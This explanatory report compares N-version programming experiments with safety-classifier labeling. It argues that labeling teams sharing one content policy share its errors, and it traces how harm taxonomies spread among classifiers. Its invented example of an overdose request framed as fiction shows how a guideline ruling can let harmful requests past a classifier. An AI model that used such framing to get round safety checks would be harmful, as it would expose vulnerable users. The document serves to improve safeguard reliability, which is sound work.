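# Shared content policies and coincident errors in separately labeled safety data

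## Background: safety labels, content policies and independently written software

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts text into allowed and disallowed. AI developers use these classifiers to check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Traditional classifiers learn what counts as harmful from labeled examples, so they tend to reproduce mistakes in the labels. A developer can guard against this by having two teams label data separately and training one classifier on each team's labels, in the hope that the two classifiers will make different mistakes. How well this works depends on what the teams share. If both teams use the same document to define harm, an error in that document affects both sets of labels.

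Software engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. To make critical programs more reliable, they had separate teams write the same program from one set of requirements, and they measured how often the resulting programs failed together. Much of their vocabulary applies to labeled data, though the comparison fails in one important respect.

### From a policy clause to a label

In an invented example, a user types, "I'm writing a novel in which a character takes an overdose of a common painkiller. How many tablets would she need?"

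Whether a chatbot should answer depends on the developer's content policy, which defines what content is harmful or disallowed. (A usage policy, which tells customers what they may do with a product, is one kind.) The policy uses a harm taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions, and the novelist's request falls under self-harm. Suppose the self-harm clause disallows requests for methods, doses or instructions, but allows requests for help with fiction, including fiction that depicts self-harm. The people who apply the clause also receive a labeling guideline with instructions, examples and rulings on edge cases. One ruling might be that any request mentioning a novel, script or game counts as help with fiction. A labeler who notices both the dose and the novel in the request applies this ruling and enters "allowed", and the dataset keeps only the request and that label.

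Developers divide this documentation in different ways. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, uses three documents, described in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). The first contains the taxonomy and a rubric for scoring each response on two scales, Legitimization and Enablement. The second converts those scores into "violating" or "non-violating", and the third gives worked examples. MLCommons separated the scoring from the thresholds so that it could revise either without changing the other. At the other extreme, the public safety datasets BeaverTails and WildGuardMix offer safe/unsafe labels without detailed guidelines, as Oesterling, Ren and colleagues point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026).

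The developer then trains a model on thousands of labeled items, adjusting it until its predictions match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that this training doesn't use the policy text, so the classifier has to infer the policy from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If a few hundred dose requests framed as fiction were marked "allowed", the classifier would therefore learn that mentioning a novel makes a dose request acceptable. It might well apply the same rule to requests framed as screenplays or role-playing games, even if no labeler ever saw one.

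Developers also use this chain on purpose. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost everything in the field. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's rules, made new training data from them and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the system then diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. Most of that improvement was in false positives, where a classifier flags content outside its scope. The opposite mistake is a false negative, where the classifier misses content it should catch. If the novelist's request is in fact dangerous, training a classifier on the label "allowed" is likely to cause a false negative.

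Some newer classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, take the policy itself as input when classifying content, rather than labeled examples. Labels are still useful because classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labeled samples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI reports. The company also began developing a similar internal tool by rewarding a model for matching human experts' judgments.

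### Why label twice

Safety labels are noisy. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the drugs-and-weapons portion of BeaverTails, any two of them disagreed on roughly 10–20% of the samples, and the researchers expect human annotators to disagree more. A developer who trains on one set of labels also trains on that set's errors.

With two separately labeled datasets, the developer can train two classifiers and block a request if either one flags it. A harmful request then gets through only when both miss it, but each classifier adds its own false positives.

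Defense in depth is the engineering strategy of using several protections, each of which could prevent an accident alone. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the arithmetic for AI safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If all ten failed under exactly the same conditions, the combined failure rate would be one in ten, the same as for a single technique. The same reasoning applies to a pair of labeled datasets.

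### N-version programming

N-version programming means writing several programs separately from one specification, the document that defines a correct output. In software, the specification is the statement of requirements. All the versions run on the same input, another component compares their outputs, and the system uses the majority's answer. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, name Charles Babbage as probably the first person to recommend the underlying idea of using two computers, at a time when computers were people who did calculations.

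When two versions of a program disagree, no majority can settle which is right, so engineers have treated the disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg in which the signals turned red whenever two programs gave different results. Two safety classifiers that block a request when either one flags it work on the same principle. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, notes that such a pair is unsafe only if both members are faulty.

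Here, a fault is a defect in a program, a policy or a dataset, and a failure is a wrong output on a particular input. A single fault can cause many failures. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault dormant until something activates it. A program that mishandles points exactly on a boundary runs correctly until it receives such a point. The ruling about novels is likewise dormant for nearly every item in a dataset, but it produces a wrong label on each dangerous dose request that mentions a novel.

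A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions are wrong on the same input. These are the failures that redundancy cannot repair, and their number depends heavily on whether the versions fail independently. Suppose that two programs each fail on 1% of inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, the first program fails on 100. If the failures are independent, the second program is no more likely to fail on those 100 than on any others, so it fails on 1% of them, which is a single input:

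0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

At the other end of the range, both programs fail on the same 100 inputs, so the second version is useless as a check on the first. Even a modest overlap weakens the check. If 10 of the 100 inputs that cause the first program to fail also cause the second to fail, coincident failures are ten times as common as independence predicts, although neither program fails more often than before.

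Keeping the teams apart does not guarantee that their programs fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues complain that writers use "independence" loosely, both for teams that do not communicate and for failures that are statistically unrelated, and that only the second meaning has a formal definition. When Knight and Leveson tested separately written programs, the programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures were statistically independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Probability models express this with a difficulty function, which gives the probability that a version produced by a given process fails on each input.

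### Where the comparison with labeling holds, and where it breaks

The parts of the two activities correspond as follows.

| Software | Safety labeling |
|---|---|
| Requirements document | Content policy |
| Programmer or programming team | Labeling team |
| Program | Labeled dataset, with the classifier trained on it |
| Input | Item to classify |
| Coincident failure | Both versions wrong on the same item |

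The third row needs the classifier because a dataset is a finite list of judged items, whereas a program returns an output even for inputs that nobody anticipated. Including the classifier adds another source of shared errors, since two classifiers built on the same underlying model may err together even if every label is right. Changing the policy or the teams would not fix this.

Labeling teams also differ from programmers in how they handle individual mistakes. Each program in the Knight and Leveson experiment had one author, whose mistakes stayed in the code unless testing caught them. Safety datasets typically settle disagreements among annotators by majority vote, according to Oesterling and colleagues. Voting removes many individual mistakes but doesn't correct a mistaken ruling that the whole team follows. The errors that remain in a carefully labeled dataset therefore probably come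 disproportionately from the documents the labelers worked from.

Safety labels also take a simpler form than the experiment's output. Each program had to produce 241 separate results for every test case, so two programs could both be wrong and still differ, and a comparison would expose them. An allowed/disallowed label has only one wrong value, so two teams that both mislabel an item always agree.

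The most serious difference is in the definition of "wrong". Knight and Leveson judged their 27 programs against a twenty-eighth, the "gold" program, which engineers had written for an earlier experiment and run on several million test cases. They counted any discrepancy with it as a failure. They conceded that all 28 programs might contain a common undetected fault, though they thought it very unlikely. Comparison with the gold program could show only whether a program computed what the requirements called for. The experiment did not test whether those requirements described a good anti-missile system, which was the programs' intended application.

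Safety labels often lack even that limited check, which leaves the policy as the only definition of a correct label. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a classifier for detecting attacks on language models, states that its taxonomy encodes one deployment policy, not a general account of harm, and that operators with a different policy should relabel the data. When the policy changes, some labels that were correct become wrong, even though the items are the same.

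Some datasets come with an expert answer key. DICES, a collection of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated, includes a "gold-standard" label from safety experts. But an answer key in labeling has less authority than the gold program had. Oesterling and colleagues found DICES annotators who marked a response unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, though the experts had labeled it safe. The researchers thought the annotators' objection had merit, since the policy left it unclear whether deflection was good enough.

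### Application errors and policy errors

According to Avižienis and colleagues, a system can fail because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification does not adequately describe what the system is for. Labeling errors can be divided the same way. An application error is a label that departs from the policy, and a policy error is a label that follows the policy on an item where the policy is wrong.

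Under the clause and ruling described earlier, the correct label for the novelist's request is "allowed". A tired labeler who sees the word "overdose" and enters "disallowed" has made an application error. A colleague who enters "allowed" has applied the policy correctly, but a reader in danger could use the number of tablets just as easily whether or not the request mentions a novel. If the clause was meant to keep such information from people at risk, the colleague's label is a policy error, and the tired labeler's mistake happens to serve that purpose better. Policy errors can also be overcautious. A clause that banned every question about doses would lead careful labelers to disallow a parent's question about how much children's medicine to give.

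Calling something a policy error requires a standard outside the policy, such as the harm the developer meant to prevent or a clinician's judgment, and people can dispute that standard. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in engineered systems, where a defect in the specification may become apparent only through its consequences and identifying a failure can take judgment. Content policies leave more room for dispute, but if a developer states the purpose of a clause, others can at least check the clause against that purpose.

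Separate teams' application errors may be more or less independent, but teams that use the same policy share its errors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 items are dangerous dose requests presented as fiction, and two teams perfectly follow the policy's mistaken ruling on such requests. They agree on all 10,000 items and are wrong together on 100. If the ruling is corrected and each team instead independently mislabels a random 1% of items, each team's error rate is still 1%, but the teams disagree on about 198 items and are wrong together on about one.

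| | Mistaken policy, perfect labeling | Correct policy, independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per team | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement between teams | 100% | about 98% |
| Items both teams get wrong | 100 | about 1 |

Agreement is higher in the case with a hundred times as many coincident errors. A more refined statistic would not help. Cohen's kappa, for example, corrects agreement for chance, but it uses the same two columns of labels and gives the first pair of teams a perfect score. Software researchers have made the same mistake. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments treated the output of a pair of programs as correct whenever the programs agreed, so errors common to both could go unnoticed.

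Disagreement, by contrast, carries information about the policy. Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple, readable model to each annotator's labels and compare the models to find out why annotators differ. They distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, ambiguous policy wording, and real differences in values. The method can locate a clause that people read in two ways, but it can't detect a wrong clause that everyone reads the same way unless someone declines to follow it. A labeler who marks the novelist's request "disallowed" because she thinks the fiction ruling is dangerous has, by definition, made an application error. Her label may also be the only evidence of the policy error in the dataset. If quality control trains her to follow the ruling, the agreement score will rise and that evidence will be lost.

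## What the software experiments found about specifications and shared faults

Labeling teams that share a policy share its errors. It is harder to predict whether they will also make the same mistakes when applying it, and whether the policy's wording would be to blame. Experiments with independently written programs provide evidence on both questions. The best-known experiment found many shared failures, but the researchers did not blame the specification.

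### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In an experiment published in 1986, Knight and Leveson gave one requirements document to students in graduate and senior classes at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine, and each student wrote a program for a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and checks them against fifteen "launch interceptor conditions". For example, one condition is met if at least one set of three consecutive points cannot fit inside a circle of a given radius. The program then combines the fifteen results into a decision to launch or not.

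To isolate the students from one another, the researchers told them not to discuss the project and answered questions about the requirements only by email. If a question exposed a general flaw in the requirements document, they sent the answer to everyone. Each finished program had to pass a set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. The set was different for each program because a common set could have filtered out faults that the programs shared. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs.

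The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly under 1% of the total. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Most of these cases involved two, three or four programs, though eight of the 27 failed together on each of two inputs.

Some coincidences would occur by chance, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

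P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

where each p is one program's failure rate. The probability P₁ that exactly one program fails is a sum with one term per program: its failure rate multiplied by the success rates of all the others. That leaves P = 1 − P₀ − P₁ as the probability that two or more fail. With the failure rates that the experiment measured, P comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The observed count was ten times that. The statistic z measures the gap in standard deviations:

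z = (1,255 − 1,000,000 × P) / √(1,000,000 × P × (1 − P)) = 100.51.

Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The failure counts suggest that students made the same mistakes even when they had different teachers. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on every one of them. Version 20 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, so by chance the two would probably not have failed together even once. Experience didn't help much either. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also turned up in other programs.

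### How the programs came to fail together

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. They described two of the shared faults in detail.

One shared fault concerned the comparison of angles. Because computers round real numbers, programmers had to make every comparison, under the requirements, with a supplied function that uses only the six most significant digits. Four programmers compared the cosines of the angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference. Near 180 degrees, however, the cosine hardly changes as the angle changes, so two angles that differ in the fifth digit can have cosines that agree in the first six. For example, if a condition holds for angles below 3.14010 radians and the actual angle is 3.14000, a program that compares the angles finds that the condition holds. The cosines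 are about −0.99999889 and −0.99999873, which the supplied function treats as equal, so a program that compares cosines finds that the condition does not hold.

The four programmers all made the mistake behind this fault, which caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs. But it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times in the million tests.

The other fault concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect such a line by choosing one point as a vertex and measuring the angle between the directions to the other two. The angle is zero if the vertex is at one end of the line and 180 degrees if it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One of their programs failed on 231 inputs as a result, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs, so the first program was useless as a check on the second for this fault.

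Programs can also fail together without having a fault in common. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that apparently different logical errors produced correlated failures. They concluded that some special-case inputs cause difficulty in several parts of the solution at once. They also doubted that minor changes in the programmers' working environment would have prevented many of these faults.

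In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson recall being puzzled at first that some of the faults that produced coincident failures were in totally unrelated parts of the programs. They concluded that each input sends a program along a particular path through its code, and two programs can both compute the wrong function for that input even though the faulty statements on their paths look nothing alike. Their chief critic, Avižienis, thought a more rigorous development process would have eliminated most of the faults.

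A later experiment sponsored by NASA provides a concrete case. Twenty two-person teams wrote a program for an aircraft's navigation unit, whose sensors are mounted on four faces. The program runs a check on each of the six pairs of faces to find out whether a sensor has gone wrong. In the case that programmers had in mind, one bad face fails its checks against the other three. On some rare inputs, four of the six checks fail. Walker and Caglayan (1991), in *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, found five programs that mishandled this case, each with different code:

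- One declared the whole system failed because more than one face had several failed checks.
- Another also declared the system failed, but because a branch of its code treated four, five and six failed checks alike.
- One counted every failed check twice, once for each face. It was ready for a total of six but not for eight, so it never looked for the faulty sensor.
- One fixed on the first failed check it came to and ignored some of the other possibilities, which led it astray only for certain combinations.
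- The last grouped four, five and six failed checks together and then did nothing about them.

None of the teams had planned properly for four failed checks, but a reviewer who compared these five programs line by line might not have recognized the common problem.

Bishop describes how programs can fail together more often than independence predicts, even without a common mistake. Most of the launch conditions hold if at least one set of points passes some test. A program that misjudges one set will still give the right answer if another set passes, so its error is visible only when no other set passes. Whether another set passes depends on the input, which is the same for every program. Suppose two programs independently misjudge something on 1% of inputs, but such errors can show on only a tenth of inputs. Each program then visibly fails on 0.1% of inputs. If those visible failures were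 independent, the programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 of inputs, or ten in a million.

Bishop's analysis indicates that this masking could multiply coincident failures in the launch interceptor problem by ten or even a hundred, and he regards the problem as close to a worst case. Coincident failures in the 1986 experiment were about ten times as common overall as chance predicts, so masking may explain much of the excess. It can hardly explain why versions 8 and 20 failed together about a thousand times as often as chance predicts.

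Content policies often have the same structure, since an item is disallowed if any one category of harm applies. A team that misses the self-harm in a request will still label it "disallowed" if it notices that the request also contains a weapons violation. Missing the self-harm leads to a wrong label only on items where self-harm is the only violation, and those items are the same for every team.

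### Whether the specification was to blame

Knight and Leveson considered whether the shared specification had caused the common faults in their 1986 experiment and rejected that explanation. In their opinion, none of those faults involved ambiguity, inconsistency or deficiency in the specification. An earlier three-program experiment at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina had revealed ambiguities in its requirements for the same problem, and Knight and Leveson had rewritten the document with that experience in mind. They blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the straight-line fault on a poor understanding of geometry. They also suggested that certain parts of any problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same faults. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly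 similar.

This opinion has weaker support than the finding that the failures were not independent. All 27 students worked on the same problem from the same document, and the experiment had no second group with a different document to test whether the faults would change. The researchers also did what they could to remove flaws in the specification before and during the experiment. Their result therefore shows that separate teams can fail together even when they work from a carefully prepared document, but not how much damage a poor one would do.

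In most of the early experiments, according to Bishop, a significant proportion of the faults were similar across programs, and the specification was the major cause. The KFK experiment, for example, produced three versions of a program to shut down a nuclear reactor. The researchers found 104 faults, 12 of which came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed 84 of the 92 other faults but only two of the 12 specification faults, so 10 of the 18 remaining faults came from the specification.

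| KFK experiment | Specification faults | Other faults |
|---|---|---|
| Found in total | 12 | 92 |
| Left after acceptance testing | 10 | 8 |

Bishop's explanation is that testing tends to catch design and coding faults earlier. Another reason is probably that testers need to know the correct output, and if they work it out from the same incomplete document, they may fill the gap the same way the programmer did. Quality control that checks labels only against the guideline has the same weakness.

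A flawed specification can cause different errors in different programs. In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a simple reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and the quality control was good, and a comparison of the finished programs revealed no design faults. All seven faults came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements. But the programmers had interpreted the requirements differently, so five of the faults each occurred in only one program, and the other two each occurred in two. Using two specifications for the three programs may also have helped to prevent shared errors.

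A follow-up study used early PODS programs in which the researchers could switch individual faults on and off, and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures on the same input. Most of the pairs that coincided far more often than chance predicts were related to known problems in the requirements. Some other pairs never coincided, because one program's fault only changed correct 0s to 1s and the other's only changed correct 1s to 0s. Similarly, when labels have only two values, two teams can't both be wrong on the same item if one errs only by allowing too much and the other only by disallowing too much, although their combined error rate may be high.

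The NASA experiment shows how difficult it can be to identify the cause of shared faults. Its specification was rough. Bishop reports an average of 150 questions per team, compared with 11 in a later flight-control experiment. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an account of the system testing, counts 61 distinct faults, seven of which appeared in more than one program. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. Specification ambiguities caused the only two difficult ones.

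Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, divide the shared faults more finely and find more mixed causes. Fifteen of the twenty programs did not compute certain values for sensors that had failed before the program ran. Vouk and McAllister attribute this both to an unclear and possibly ambiguous passage in the specification and to the programmers' limited knowledge of navigation systems. All but one of the programs had trouble detecting sensor failures, the unit's most important function. Only two of the 14 faults in that group were clearly due to ambiguity.

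Vouk and McAllister sorted the shared faults by main cause and attributed eleven to incomplete analysis of the problem and ten to inadequate knowledge. Unclear requirements or other communication problems were the main cause of only five, but a main or contributing cause of eleven. The researchers also suspected that misunderstandings between the specification's writers and the programmers had influenced many faults that looked like ordinary programming errors. An unclear passage may cause errors mainly among people who lack the background to guess what it means.

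Before the main round of testing, the organizers added to the specification the clarifications and amendments they had sent to programmers during development. The tests then eliminated the specification faults, and more than 900,000 further simulated flight inputs turned up no new ones. The faults that survived were mostly subtle errors of knowledge or analysis. In the KFK experiment, by contrast, most of the specification faults had survived acceptance testing. Testing seems much better at removing these faults once somebody has noticed the problem and corrected the specification. The "golden" program used as the answer key also needed correcting, after inspection during the tests uncovered a fault in it.

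### AI agents repeat the experiment

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the launch interceptor experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and revise programs. The researchers used 23 models, since superseded, in five agent systems. They gave each model the 1986 specification word for word and asked it to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs.

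| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Most failures by one program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | 115.36 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |

In each experiment, 21 programs failed at least once. (Ron and colleagues give the 1986 figure as 24, but the original failure counts show 21.) The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but still 3.7 times as often as independence predicts. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

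The failures were concentrated in conditions 9 and 14, which ask whether three points can fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many agents instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For some triangles the two circles are the same, but for flat triangles the circumcircle is much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13, so a program that uses the circumcircle would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

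The specification is clear that the test is only whether a circle of the given size can contain the points. The agents that went wrong used a familiar formula instead of the one they needed. Condition 2 applies the same test to consecutive points, yet far fewer of the failures occurred there, possibly because of Bishop's masking effect. Conditions 9 and 14 apply to points separated by a set number of others in the list, which leaves fewer groups of three to check. If a program misjudges one group, another group is therefore less likely to hide the error.

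The specification has a defect in conditions 3 and 10, which hold if an angle differs from 180 degrees by more than a given margin. An angle can be measured in either direction, so a right angle is 90 degrees one way and 270 the other. According to the glossary, programmers could use either direction. That is true in exact arithmetic, but the specification also requires them to compare numbers to only six digits, and the two instructions conflict.

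Ron and colleagues' reference program measured angles in one direction, while some programs written with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro measured them in the other, which the glossary allowed. Those programs were counted as wrong in borderline cases, where rounding to six digits made the result depend on the direction. For example, suppose an angle of 0.099999 radians has to be less than 0.100000. The two numbers still differ at six digits, so the condition holds. Measured in the other direction, the angle is 6.183186 and has to be greater than 6.183185. Both numbers round to 6.18319, so the condition does not hold.

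The glossary entry was already in the 1986 document, so that document had more defects than Knight and Leveson believed. They may still be correct in their narrower claim that no common fault in their experiment involved such a defect.

Nearly all the coincident failures in this experiment came from the circle problem, which the specification described clearly but many agents got wrong. The Rust programs failed only on conditions 9 and 14, both circle conditions, and two or more Rust programs failed together on 419 inputs. The circle conditions therefore account for at least 419 of the 429 coincident failures, leaving at most ten for the angle conditions and everything else. These counts conflict with Ron and colleagues' own summary, in which they trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification.

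Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and let the majority decide each output. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs in a million, and groups of three on 131. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which had produced more than half of all the failures. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, but when two programs in a group made the circle mistake, voting did not help on the inputs where that mistake mattered.

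The students' programs had benefited more from being grouped. Knight and Leveson put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a group of three, a seventeenfold improvement. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, groups of three would have failed on about one input in a million instead of 40.

### Hard, ambiguous and omitted cases in labeling

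These experiments suggest that a labeling team working from a policy can make errors on three kinds of cases. A case is hard if the policy is clear but people tend to misapply it, ambiguous if careful readers can interpret the relevant passage in more than one way, and omitted if the policy gives no instruction about it. The three kinds differ in how likely two teams are to make the same error and how likely anyone is to notice it.

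The self-harm clause in the earlier example disallows requests for methods, doses or instructions. Suppose a user asks in one message how strong a certain tablet is, in another how body weight affects the drug, and in a third how much of it the liver can process. Together, these messages amount to a request for a dangerous dose, which the clause plainly covers, but labelers who judge each message separately will probably miss it. This is a hard case, like the circle problem. Separate teams with separately worded guidelines could easily make the same mistake, just as agents that wrote in different languages did. A worked example or better training would probably help more than a new definition of "dose".

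The word "dose" is also ambiguous, since it might or might not include the maximum safe amount printed on the packet. If one team disallows questions about that amount and the other allows them, someone will examine the passage to resolve the disagreement. But if both teams read it the same way, the ambiguity may go unnoticed until an expert who reads it differently marks them both wrong. That judgment might deserve no more authority than the one against the Gemini programs, which followed a reading the glossary permitted.

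When a policy omits a case, labelers have to supply their own rule. If the clause doesn't mention extreme fasting, for example, one team might treat a request for a ten-day fasting plan as self-harm and another as diet advice. The PODS teams mostly filled such gaps differently, so comparing their programs could expose the faults. But they worked in three countries and partly from different specifications. Labelers who share a language, an employer and a training course may well fill the same gap in the same way.

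## How one policy reaches separate labeling teams

If a policy omits a case and two teams fill the gap differently, their disagreement can reveal the gap. But labeling teams usually also receive instructions, worked examples, corrections and answers to other labelers' questions, and each of these makes the teams more likely to fill a gap in the same way.

The table traces these documents from the first idea of a harm to the trained classifier. It shows a likely arrangement when one developer hires both teams, though practice varies.

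| Step | What exists in writing | Who usually writes it | Same for a second team? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of the harm | Little, perhaps a statement of purpose | The developer's policy staff or a standards group | Yes, indirectly |
| Harm taxonomy | Categories and definitions | The same people, often adapting a public list | Yes |
| Content policy | What each category allows and disallows | The same people | Yes |
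| Labeling guideline | Instructions and edge-case rulings | Policy staff or the labeling project's leads | Usually |
| Worked examples | Sample items with explained answers | Project leads | Usually |
| Test questions | Items with known answers | Project leads | Often |
| Rulings on disputed items | Corrections and answers to questions | Project leads or senior labelers | Yes if the developer issues them, no if each team settles its own |
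| Final labels | One label per item | Labelers, often by majority vote | No |
| Classifier | The model's weights | The developer's engineers | No, but the underlying model may be the same |

### One standard for two companies

MLCommons has documented the early steps in detail for AILuminate, its chatbot safety benchmark. According to *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), an open working group made up mostly of researchers and engineers chose the hazards by consensus, without a public comment period. The resulting assessment standard contains a taxonomy of twelve hazards, a description of acceptable and unacceptable responses for each, and eight principles for edge cases. It therefore serves as taxonomy, content policy and labeling guideline at once.

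MLCommons hired two companies to label chatbot responses under this standard. Three raters judged each response "violating" or "nonviolating", and the majority decided the label. MLCommons used the labels to train the models that grade chatbots, so it considered consistent rules across all labelers essential. Under the first of the eight principles, labelers must judge by the policy regardless of their personal beliefs. This is sensible for a benchmark, since a chatbot's grade shouldn't depend on which company labeled its responses. But because both companies apply the same rules, hiring a second one gives little protection against a mistake in the standard.

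The request for a ten-day fasting plan in the earlier example could be labeled either way under AILuminate's self-harm category. The category disallows responses that enable disordered eating, but it allows help with actions "for which self-harm is not the desired result", such as smoking or extreme sports, and someone who fasts to lose weight doesn't want to be harmed. Labelers at both companies would have to weigh the same two phrases.

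Under another principle, labelers should lean toward "benign" when an item is ambiguous and flag it for review if they can't decide. If the fasting plan is dangerous, this default makes both companies more likely to produce the same false negative. A shared tie-breaking rule also removes the protection that two teams get from erring in opposite directions.

Hiring labeling teams in different countries would help only partly. MLCommons applies the same safety policies to every language it supports, and its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists English and French for version 1.1. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues acknowledge that the team behind the prompts and labeling guidelines was global and multilingual but wrote them in American English and in line with US cultural norms. A labeling team in Paris would bring its own background, but its guidelines would still reflect those norms.

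### How far developers share taxonomies

A developer might instead get a second opinion from another organization's dataset or classifier, but that opinion may be less independent than it appears.

Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, takes its categories largely from MLCommons. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes that version as aligned with the MLCommons hazard taxonomy. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 lists categories based on the same taxonomy, plus one for the abuse of tools that run code. Llama Guard 4 and AILuminate define self-harm violations in nearly identical words, as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" intentional self-harm, and both give suicide, self-injury and disordered eating as the examples. But the Llama Guard definition does not include AILuminate's allowance for smoking and extreme sports, so a labeler who had only Llama Guard's definition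 might judge the fasting plan differently.

NVIDIA's classifiers use a taxonomy from Aegis 2.0, a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (*Aegis2.0*, 2025) chose the taxonomy's core categories from overlaps with four existing schemes: OpenAI's moderation service, Google's Perspective service, Llama Guard and an earlier MLCommons benchmark. Some of the same people worked on both Aegis 2.0 and AILuminate, including Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA, the first author of both papers.

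The taxonomy has since spread through NVIDIA's products. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* lists 23 categories, matching the 21 harm categories in Aegis 2.0 plus "Other" and "Needs Caution". NVIDIA's *nemotron 3 content safety* links its taxonomy to the Aegis 2.0 dataset. The newer model in *nemotron 3.5 content safety* (2026) uses the same taxonomy by default, but developers can supply their own policy.

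Smaller projects also have practical reasons to borrow a taxonomy. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses AILuminate's hazards as its base taxonomy because this makes its classifier comparable with others and gives the paper a source to cite. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* matches its 14 reported categories to those of MLCommons and an Aegis taxonomy, though it also has categories of its own, such as politics.

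Other developers write their own document and rely on it more heavily. Anthropic's method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from a "constitution", a written set of content categories. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes queries across the categories, then writes harmful and harmless responses. Another model filters out accidental refusals, further processing adds variety, and Anthropic trains its classifiers on the result. The constitution therefore shapes both which examples exist and how the classifier learns to judge them. A dataset generated from a list is much less likely than a set of real conversations to contain a harm that nobody listed. Two teams that separately generated data from one constitution would probably leave out the same harms.

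*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents another classifier of this type and also uses the constitution for testing. Its developers finalize the constitution before they produce any data, then use it to generate, audit and evaluate the data. Such an evaluation tests whether a classifier has learned the constitution, so it can't reveal errors in the constitution itself.

| Dataset or classifier | Source of its categories |
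|---|---|
| AILuminate (2025) | MLCommons working group; 12 hazards |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | MLCommons; 14 categories |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | MLCommons, plus code-interpreter abuse; 14 categories |
| Aegis 2.0 (2025) | OpenAI, Google, Llama Guard and MLCommons, plus suggestions from labelers; 21 harm categories |
| Nemotron 3 Content Safety | Aegis 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026) | Aegis 2.0 by default, or the user's own policy |
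| License-aware distillation recipe (2026) | AILuminate |
| *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) | Its own deployment policy, matched to MLCommons and Aegis |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | Anthropic's constitution |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) | Its developers' constitution |

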